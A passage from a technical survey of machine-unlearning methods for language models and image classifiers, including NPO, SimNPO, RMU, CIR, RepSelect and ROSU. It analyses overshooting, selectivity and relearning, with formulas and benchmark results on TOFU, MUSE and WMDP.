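In this model, every positive $\rho$ overshoots the retrained solution. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the retained output is about as far from its target as it was before unlearning, but on the other side. Doubling $\rho$ from 1 to 2 makes the error twelve times larger, and when $\rho$ is slightly above 2, the retain term can no longer stop the ascent.

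With the usual language-model loss, the objective may have no minimum even when $\rho$ is small. If the model can distinguish the forget set from the retained set, it can keep lowering the probability of the forgotten answers while the loss on the retained ones stays bounded. The objective then falls without limit unless something else, such as a weight penalty, stops it.

### Negative preference optimisation

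Zhang and colleagues slow the ascent instead. Their method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats each forgotten answer as a rejected one with no preferred partner, and minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

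where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one, with each example multiplied by the weight

$$W = \frac{2\pi^\beta}{\pi^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta}$$

At the start, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the weight is 1. As the answer becomes less probable, the weight shrinks. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the answer's log probability has fallen by 20, $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$ is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and the weight is 0.27/1.135, or about 0.24.

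The table shows how this brake works if each unweighted ascent step lowers the log probability by 1.

| Fall in log probability | NPO weight | Steps with ascent | Steps with NPO (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | 760 |
| 100 | 0.00009 | 100 | 110,000 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression with nearly orthogonal forget inputs, the distance the model moves grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under negative preference optimization (NPO).

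NPO still has no target, since its loss is lowest when the forgotten answers have zero probability, but it gives the developer far more time to stop. It also works better with a retain term. When the task was to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, increasing the weight of that term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers like those a retrained model would write. Raising the weight to 5 made forgetting worse.

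### SimNPO

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to NPO's use of the original model as its reference. Because every weight starts at 1, NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent, and they found that it loses more general performance in the early passes than their alternative. NPO also compares the probabilities of whole answers, so how fast the weights shrink depends on answer length. Suppose the average loss per token rises by 2.4. The log probability of a ten-token answer falls by 24 and that of a fifty-token answer by 120, so with $\beta = 0.1$ NPO's weight is 0.17 for the short answer and 0.00001 for the long one. In one TOFU test, NPO matched the retrained model less well on the shorter half of the forgotten answers (0.58 on a scale where 1 is best) than on the longer half (0.81).

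Their method, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the average log probability per token:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\ln \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\ln \pi(y\mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The version here leaves out an optional margin, which the researchers usually set to zero. If $\ell$ is the average loss per token, each example's weight is

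$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2e^{-\beta \ell}}{1+e^{-\beta \ell}}$$

Figures from Zhao and colleagues may explain why this can work well. On 200 forgotten TOFU answers, the original model had an average loss of 0.13 per token, and a model retrained without those answers had an average of 2.5. With $\beta = 2.5$, the second factor in the weight falls from 0.84 at the original model's average loss to 0.004 at the retrained model's. SimNPO therefore nearly stops at about the average loss that retraining would produce, but only because of the value of $\beta$. The retrained model's loss also varies widely between answers. Matching it meant an average rise of 1.2 in the quarter of answers where it was lowest, and 3.5 in the quarter where it was highest.

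### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, changes the model's internal activity instead of acting directly on its answers. Let $h(x)$ be the activity at a chosen layer and $h_{\text{orig}}(x)$ the original model's activity there. RMU minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert^2$$

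Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term replaces the activity on dangerous text with a meaningless pattern that the later layers can't use. The second term keeps the activity on retained text close to what it was before training.

Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a definite end point, because both terms of its loss are lowest at a finite target. That target is unrelated to what a model retrained without the data would compute, so RMU is a poor way to imitate such a model, though it is a natural choice for removing an ability.

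The overlap problem remains. Suppose a layer receives (1, 0) for a dangerous passage and (0.6, 0.8) for a harmless one. A gradient step on the first term that shifts the layer's output for the dangerous passage shifts its output for the harmless one 0.6 times as far, until the retain term corrects it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activity regardless of which features it contains, although dangerous and harmless knowledge can share features. The size of the target also matters, because a $c$ that suits one layer may be too small for another with stronger activity. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant called Adaptive RMU that scales the target to the length of the original activity.

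### When ascent moves away from the retrained model

Overshooting would matter less if ascent at least set out in the right direction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that it may not. They begin with forget sets chosen at random. As noted earlier, a retrained model should be about as accurate on such a set as on test data. For a forget set of size $m$,

$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{forget}}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

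With only 100 examples, the upper limit on the probability of a 5-percentage-point difference is above 1, so it is uninformative. But when the forgotten examples are a large random set, a method that drives accuracy on them far below test accuracy can't be matching the result of retraining without them.

For forget sets that aren't random, the researchers use the simple classifier described earlier, in which a helpful feature appeared in 90 of 900 retained examples and 10 of 100 forget examples. The table shows the weight each kind of training converges to when the feature is rarer or more common in the forget set. The middle row is the earlier case.

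| Forget examples with the feature | Original | Retrained | Descent on retained, ascent on forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.567 | 0.352 |
| 10 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.602 | 0.567 | falls without limit |

In the first row, the feature is rarer in the forget set than in the retain set, so retraining makes the model rely on it slightly more. Descent-ascent lowers the weight from the first step, so stopping early only limits the harm. The researchers prove that the retrained and descent-ascent solutions lie on opposite sides of the original whenever the feature is no more common in the forget set than in the retain set. In the last row, descent-ascent starts in the right direction but passes the retrained weight and keeps going, so it would work only if someone knew when to stop it.

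Training on the retain set after unlearning doesn't always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct a small problem in which two of four identical examples are in the forget set. Descent-ascent raises the loss on those two and lowers it on the other two. These effects cancel exactly, so the method behaves as if all four were gone. It then leads to a decision boundary that gets 10 of the 12 retained examples right, while retraining keeps one that gets 11 right. The worse boundary is a local minimum, so further training on the retain set may not move the model away from it.

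The tests on real images used ResNet-9 networks and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The nine forget sets had 10, 100 or 500 images, some chosen at random and others because they strongly influenced the model's predictions. For each combination of method and settings, the researchers compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones, and reported the results for every combination instead of only the best.

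Most runs of gradient ascent and descent-ascent either hardly changed the network or broke it. When the images to forget were ten random ones, some ascent runs matched retraining without much damage, but only with a particular learning rate and stopping time that the developer could not have known in advance. With one set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. The clearest success was descent-ascent on another chosen set, where some runs brought the network closer to a retrained one without breaking it. Those runs used about a quarter of the compute of retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

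Mavrothalassitis and colleagues exempt methods that don't try to worsen performance on the forget set. These include influence functions, which estimate how the parameters would change if the examples had been absent from training, and certified methods, which come with a proven guarantee. The researchers also recommend considering methods that return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain from there, or that add random noise. Their argument is weaker when the aim is to remove an ability, because poor performance on the forget set is then the purpose, though damage to performance on the retained data still matters.

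### Comparing methods by their outputs

Developers usually tune unlearning methods by their forget and retain losses, which can hide large differences in behaviour. Zhao and colleagues compared five methods by how far their outputs were from a retrained model's, using small networks trained on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. The forget set was either 200 random images or every image of one digit. The table gives the typical difference in each logit.

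| Method | Random: forget set | Random: retain set | One digit: forget set | One digit: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| NPO | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| SimNPO | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Projected gradient difference | 0.449 | 0.438 | 0.509 | 0.440 |
| Single Newton step | 0.455 | 0.416 | 0.728 | 0.470 |

The projected version removes the parts of each update that line up with gradients on sampled retained examples. The Newton step uses curvature to move towards the retrained solution in one update. In a linear model it would reach that solution exactly, so its large gap here comes from the limits of the approximation or of the reference.

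When the task was to forget one digit, the first four methods had almost the same forget loss, between 4.37 and 4.40, and none of the resulting models classified any image of that digit correctly. But the distance between their outputs on the digit and the retrained model's was up to 57 times larger with one method than with another. Forgetting a whole digit also produced larger gaps than forgetting random images. Judging by the formula, this was mainly because the retrained model's error on the forget set was 4.6 times as large, while self-leverage was only 1.6 times as large and cross-leverage 1.3 times.

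The low figures in the first three rows are weak evidence that these methods unlearn well. The researchers set $\rho$ by a stability rule, which gave it an average of about 0.001, so the methods did little except train on the retain set. The reference model was also trained on the retain set, with the same starting point, optimiser and number of steps. SimNPO's lead when forgetting a digit has a similar cause. Zhao and colleagues traced it to weights so small, about 0.0001, that they switched off the forget term. Swapping the $\beta$ values of NPO and SimNPO reversed the result.

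They then tested whether leverage can predict damage in a language model. Using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and TOFU, they calculated approximate leverage scores before any unlearning and used them to rank 400 retained examples by expected change. The rank correlation with the actual deviation from the retrained model was between 0.26 and 0.49, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. For forgotten examples it was between 0.14 and 0.29, apart from one case close to zero. Leverage therefore predicted changes on retained data well above chance, but simpler measures did about as well. Ranking the retained examples by the size of their gradients or by their loss before unlearning was more accurate in four of the five comparisons.

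The table below compares forgetting with damage in the same runs. Each figure is the average KL divergence per answer token from the model trained without the forget set, so zero would be perfect in both columns.

| Method | Authors to forget | Forget set | Retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 3.49 | 0.69 |
| NPO | 1% | 1.69 | 0.14 |
| Gradient difference | 5% | 5.32 | 1.18 |
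| NPO | 5% | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| SimNPO | 5% | 2.29 | 0.07 |

SimNPO damaged answers on the retained data far less than NPO did, but its answers on the forget set were further from the retrained model's. NPO did more than five times as much damage to answers on the retained data when forgetting 5% of the authors instead of 1%.

### Benchmark results

TOFU has 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions each. Developers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some, called the forget set. Because the authors don't exist, developers can get a proper reference by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set, which takes little compute. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer correct answers to wrong ones. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference.

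Fan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 5% of the authors. The last column shows how much the model's answers about the retained authors overlap with the correct answers.

| Method | Forget quality | General utility | Overlap on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
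| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO's answers about authors it was supposed to remember lost almost half of their overlap with the correct answers, although it looks nearly perfect in the first two columns. The utility score doesn't reflect this loss because it combines nine measures, and some of those about real authors and world facts went up. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares methods only at checkpoints that keep at least 95% of the original utility. That makes comparisons fairer, but SimNPO kept 94% here, just below that threshold, so a similar rule could accept a model that does much worse on data close to the forget set.

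MUSE tests whether a model can forget news articles or books. On the news articles, none of the methods that Fan and colleagues tested came close to the retrained model in both forgetting the articles and preserving performance on retained data.

| Method | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
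| Gradient difference | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| NPO | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 44.8 | 39.7 |

Gradient difference produced about the right amount of forgetting but lost nearly half of the retained knowledge. NPO lost almost a third of it and produced very little forgetting. The book test damages retained knowledge more because it uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan encyclopaedia about them as the retain set. In that test, retained knowledge fell from 67.0 to 48.3 with SimNPO, 23.7 with NPO and 0.1 with gradient difference. *EvoMU* (2026) also reports that several methods remove knowledge of the books well but severely damage what they should keep.

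A newer method preserves much more. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, first train the model to memorise the forget set even better, with a KL penalty on the retained data. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{orig}} - \theta_{\text{memorised}})$$

Both training losses have a lower limit, and the developer sets the length of the reverse move with $\alpha$. On MUSE, the best version scored 54.8 on retained material, against 55.2 for the original model. On the forgotten material it scored 0.8, while the retrained model scored 33.1. This may suit someone who wants the material gone, but the method removed far more than retraining did, so the result doesn't closely match a model that never saw the material.

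Results for the older methods vary greatly between papers. On TOFU, Huang and colleagues report a utility of 0.63 for gradient ascent with Llama-2-7B, while Fan and colleagues report zero. For SimNPO, the two papers give forget qualities of 0.02 and 0.99. Differences in the length and strength of training are a likely reason, because the result of a method with no natural stopping point depends heavily on when the researchers stop it.

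*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can lower scores on WMDP's biosecurity questions without greatly lowering scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But MMLU covers so many subjects that a loss confined to ordinary biology might barely affect the score. One would expect the most spillover in ordinary biology, because the forget set consists of biomedical papers used to write the questions and the usual retain set consists of general biology papers. Low scores on the dangerous questions are also limited evidence of unlearning. *K-Bench* (2026) criticises all three benchmarks for observing a model through one output channel, which for WMDP is multiple-choice answers. A model can fail such a test and still reveal the same knowledge when it writes freely or uses tools.

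## Making unlearning updates more selective

Many unlearning methods damage retained abilities and then try to repair them by training on the retain set. More selective methods try to avoid the damage by restricting which weights or directions an update can change.

### Repairing damage and avoiding it

Suppose a linear model with two weights has to forget the example (1, 1) and keep its output on (1, 0). Both examples use the first weight, but only the forget example uses the second. If gradient descent lowers the output on (1, 1) by 1, each weight falls by 0.5, and so does the output on (1, 0). Training on the retained example then raises the first weight by 0.5, which restores the output on (1, 0) but undoes half of the unlearning. Lowering only the second weight, by 1, would have lowered the output on (1, 1) by the same amount without changing the output on (1, 0).

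With gradient difference, or NPO with a retain term, the retain loss may reteach the model what the forget loss has removed. Patel and Qiu warn of this in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, saw it happen with Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text away from its original pattern. The retain term abruptly reversed the earlier unlearning within a single run.

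Patel and Qiu's solution is to take a trial step on the retain loss and then measure the forget loss. In the two-weight example, a full trial step would reset the first weight, so only changes to the second would count as forgetting.

### Disruption masking

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, filter the update weight by weight. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss, which falls as the unwanted answers become less likely, and let $g_r$ be the gradient of the retain loss. For each weight, disruption masking uses

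$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table applies this rule to four weights.

| Weight | Unlearning gradient | Retain gradient | Masked gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, an unmasked step would lower the unlearning loss by about 0.074 and raise the retain loss by 0.014. The masked step lowers the unlearning loss by 0.040 and the retain loss by 0.012. Masking therefore loses almost half of the reduction in unlearning loss. The A-GEM projection would lower the unlearning loss by 0.067 and leave the retain loss unchanged to first order.

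A trained model's retain gradient is small and noisy, so its signs on a single batch are unreliable. The method therefore uses the signs of a running average over many batches. Even with the right signs, masking gives only a first-order guarantee.

The full method, MUDMAN, computes the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model trained on the forget set. Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning leaves unwanted abilities dormant, so gradients can't act on them, and that training the copy reactivates them. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length and still trains on the retain set.

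The researchers tested MUDMAN on three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, trying to remove either Python programming or knowledge of molecular biology. They measured how much unlearning remained after later fine-tuning, and reported that MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. However, they used an adapted version of TAR without its initial stage, which adds noise to the model's representations. Masking accounted for most of the improvement. It adds little computation because it reuses a retain gradient that most unlearning methods already compute.

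### Removing shared directions

A mask chosen with one set of retained examples can miss damage to others. Sondej and Yang showed this with facts about capital cities. They used one country's capital to choose which weights to mask and another's to measure the damage. With weight-by-weight masking, the damage was 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase of the forgotten fact. Masking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5%.

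Rows and columns matter because each token's gradient is the outer product of its activity and error-signal vectors. If two facts produce similar activity, their updates overlap along entire columns, even when the individual weights don't match exactly.

Their method, CIR, removes the common part of both vectors before multiplying them. It has four steps:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activity entering each feed-forward layer and the error signals coming back.
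2. Find the average activity and the directions in which activity varies most, known as principal components. Do the same for the error signals.
3. Remove these directions from each token's activity and error signal.
4. Compute the weight update from what remains.

If $m$ is the average activity scaled to length 1 and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the main directions of variation, the third step replaces the activity $a$ with

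$$a' = a - (a\cdot m)\,m, \qquad a'' = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

In the two-weight example, if (1, 0) is the shared direction, removing it from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), so the update changes only the second weight. CIR removes 24 directions of variation from the activity and 36 from the error signals. It recomputes these directions after each pass through the data because they drift.

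Sondej and Yang used CIR to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B. They stopped when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, Circuit Breakers and gradient difference achieved almost nothing, so the researchers allowed them a rise of 3%. After later fine-tuning, CIR still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best alternative on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are so large partly because the alternatives had almost no lasting effect. CIR took one to three seconds of GPU time per fact.

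*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) introduces a simpler version that makes a single update. It first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour. It then adds up the forget-set gradient for each weight matrix and splits it into singular components. It shrinks the largest components rather than removing them completely, multiplying both the activity and the error signals along component $i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the component's size and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 it adjusts. This changes a component's size from $\lambda_i$ to $\lambda_{\min}^2/\lambda_i$, so the largest component becomes the smallest. For example, components of size 10, 4 and 2 become 0.4, 1 and 2.

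The researchers' analysis of Llama suggests that the forget and retain sets share these prominent directions. The 50 strongest directions of activity on the forget set also accounted for 36% of the variation on the retain set. Some corresponded to common words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus", while weaker directions were more specific to the forget set.

RepSelect was compared with five other methods on three models and five datasets, with every method stopped at the same small KL divergence on Wikipedia text. After later fine-tuning, RepSelect had reduced the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative had. A run took 5 to 20 minutes.

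The remaining reduction was sometimes modest, such as 13% per token on a dataset about animal abuse. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi point out that this compounds, leaving a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability ($0.87^{50}$). But that figure applies to only one exact wording, and the model could express the same content in many other ways.

In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add the forget and retain gradients, then keep the large singular components of the sum and discard the small ones. RepSelect suppresses the large components of the forget gradient alone, but the two methods can still suppress the same direction. Suppose the forget and retain gradients are 3 and −3 along one direction, and 1 and 0 along another. The sum is 0 along the first direction, so the method based on the sum drops it and keeps the second. RepSelect also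 suppresses the first direction, because 3 is larger than 1. The methods disagree when both gradients are large and have the same sign.

### Retain-orthogonal steps

Cai and colleagues' method, ROSU, removes only one direction at each step, the average retain gradient $g_r$. To raise the forget loss, it takes that loss's gradient $g_f$ and subtracts the component along $g_r$, which gives a projected gradient $q$. A-GEM uses the same formula.

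Suppose $g_f = (3, 4)$ and $g_r = (1, 0)$. To first order, a step of length 0.1 along $g_f$ raises the forget loss by 0.5 and the retain loss by 0.06. A step of the same length along the projected gradient, $q = (0, 4)$, raises the forget loss by 0.4 and leaves the retain loss unchanged. For a fixed step length, projection multiplies the increase in forget loss by $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two original gradients. Here that reduces the increase by a fifth, but if $\cos\theta$ were 0.99, only 14% of the increase would remain.

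ROSU also temporarily moves the model a short distance along $q$, computes the retain gradient there, and uses that gradient to correct the original weights. The final update combines this correction with a forgetting step along $q$. The method therefore still repairs damage from forgetting, but its forgetting steps cause less of it.

When ROSU was used to make a network forget a random tenth of CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy on retained, forgotten and test images differed from a retrained network's by a total of 0.67 percentage points. The total was 2.54 for the next best method, which looks ahead without the projection, and between 8.9 and 25.9 for methods that project only the final update. ROSU took 3 minutes, compared with 34 for retraining and less than 2 for ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set.

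ROSU did not fully match retraining. A test that predicts whether an image was in a network's training data classified 47% of the forgotten images as unseen when applied to the retrained network, but only 41% when applied to the ROSU network.

ROSU's advantage over older methods was smaller when removing hazardous knowledge. A version that acts on internal activity lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biology questions from 63.7% to 28.9% and its MMLU score from 58.1% to 57.0%. RMU lowered them to 31.0% and 56.6%.

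### The nearest retained examples

*Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* focuses on the retained examples most similar to the forget set. In one experiment, a network that sorted CIFAR-100's 100 kinds of image into 20 broad groups had to forget "bee" while keeping the other four kinds of insect.

The network had learned to give bees, beetles and butterflies the same answer, "insects". The easiest way to stop it giving that answer for bees is to weaken the features that lead to "insects" in general. The network doesn't use these features to recognise trucks, so retaining pictures of trucks does little to preserve its answer for beetles.

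The paper's method deals with distant and nearby retained data in two stages. The first stage raises the forget loss and tries to keep the loss on distant data at its original level, but gives nearby data no protection. If $\Delta$ is how far the distant loss has risen, training minimises

$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda \Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2$$

and then adds $\mu\Delta$ to $\lambda$ after each step. This is an augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to enforce a constraint. With $\mu = 10$, a rise of 0.05 increases $\lambda$ by 0.5. If the rise continues, so does the increase, until the pressure to protect the distant data is strong enough.

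In a CIFAR-100 test, this stage reduced accuracy on nearby training images to 0.1%, while accuracy on distant ones stayed at 100%. Protecting the nearby images from the start made forgetting less complete, because the two goals produced conflicting gradients.

The second stage trains on the neighbours. It removes the parts of each update that lie along the gradients of the forget loss and the distant loss, so both stay nearly constant. But a constant average loss can hide relearning. If two bee images each have a loss of 5, and training changes these losses to 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 5 although the network now recognises one of the bees. The method therefore also penalises changes in the distribution of losses, measured as the average squared difference between the sorted losses before and after training.

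| Images | Measure | Average loss only | With distribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | Still labelled "insects", training images | 19.7% | 0.7% |
| Other insects | Accuracy, training images | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Other groups | Accuracy, training images | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Bees | Still labelled "insects", test images | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Other insects | Accuracy, test images | 86.7% | 80.9% |
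| Other groups | Accuracy, test images | 79.8% | 80.2% |

The penalty makes forgetting much more complete, but it lowers accuracy on new images of other insects by about 6 points.

A similar experiment with aquarium fish shows how average accuracy over the retain set can hide damage to neighbours. DELETE, a competing method, made the model forget aquarium fish completely and kept 98.4% accuracy on distant training images, but accuracy on the four other kinds of fish fell to 3.6%. Average accuracy on all retained images was still about 94.5%, because those fish are only 4 of the 99 retained kinds. The two-stage method kept 98.2% accuracy on the neighbours and 98.4% on the rest, and took 14 minutes, compared with 70 for retraining.

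The two-stage method aims to remove a behaviour, so its result differs from that of retraining. A network retrained without aquarium fish still labelled 38% of them "fish" because it had learned from other kinds of fish, whereas the two-stage method reduced this to zero.

### Whether the unlearning lasts

Later fine-tuning often restores what a model seemed to have unlearned, sometimes when the new data doesn't include the forgotten material. The two-weight example suggests why, since any training that uses the first weight can restore it. Training on (1, 0), however, can never change the second weight.

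In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) independently tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss that makes the outputs of feed-forward layers differ from the originals. The table shows accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6%, and guessing would give 25%.

| Method | MMLU (originally 65.1%) | After unlearning | After later fine-tuning | Share of the drop restored |
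|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

CIR made the unlearning more durable with both losses and nearly eliminated the damage to general knowledge, but most of the unlearned knowledge still came back with RMU. Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, also removes the dominant directions from the activity used to calculate the unlearning loss.

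They explain the difference with a linear approximation in which later training restores a fraction

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

of the change along a direction, where $\sigma^2$ is how much the activity varies in that direction, $T$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time training has restored 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it has restored only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The same formula implies that a hundred times as much training would restore 90% there too. On this account, selective unlearning makes recovery more expensive but not impossible, although Xiao and colleagues argue that some changes in weak directions would survive even very long training.

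Sondej and Yang found a related pattern in 50 unlearning runs. Later fine-tuning could reverse most of the unlearning done after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, but not the unlearning done before that. They found this threshold by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models or data.

Selectivity also seems to matter more than how far the weights move. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) scored updates by whether they changed weights that mattered more for the forget set than for the retain set. Across 24 unlearned models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.74 with the amount of knowledge that returned, compared with −0.10 for distance. However, the score mainly separates selective methods from ordinary ones and does little to predict which ordinary method's unlearning will last longer.

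Unlearning that lasts can still damage a model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues' method, which sets selected weights to zero, lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and later training on retained data did not raise it. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU preserved MMLU almost completely, but later training raised the model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 47.9% back up to 55.2%.

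The form of the update may matter too. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports that updates designed for whole weight matrices left less recoverable knowledge than updates that adjust each entry separately, for every unlearning loss tested. Protecting the retain set during unlearning is not enough to make the unlearning last. With the method in *BLADE* (2026), which also uses an augmented Lagrangian, the model forgot the smallest TOFU forget set almost perfectly at first, but later fine-tuning still weakened the result.

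### What a sampled retain set misses

Masking and ROSU use retained examples to decide which changes are safe, so they can protect other data only if it responds to those changes much as the retained examples do. As with orthogonal gradient descent, protecting some outputs can increase the damage to others. In the two-weight example, the selective update lowers the output on (0, 1) by 1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary unlearning.

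CIR and the version of RepSelect used in the main experiments partly avoid this problem because they find shared directions from the forget set alone, so they can protect any data that uses those directions, including data outside the retain set. But they assume that directions common in the forget set are the harmless ones. A harmless fact that relies on the same rare directions as the forgotten material gets no protection. The assumption is also doubtful for tendencies such as deception, which may involve features that appear in many kinds of text. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi now recommend finding the shared directions from the retain set, which worked better in their tests but makes the method depend on that sample again.

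The measured side effects come from samples too, and damage to ordinary biology might barely change the results on Wikipedia text or MMLU.

The two-stage method protects close neighbours directly, but someone has to identify them first. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* describes how to do this automatically, by selecting the retained images that most often appear among the 20 nearest to a forgotten image in the network's features. The method also tolerates some mistakes. When the researchers wrongly treated 20% of the neighbours as distant data, accuracy on neighbouring training images fell from 98.2% to 93.9%. But the mislabelled images were still in the retain set, so this test didn't measure what happens to neighbours missing from that set.
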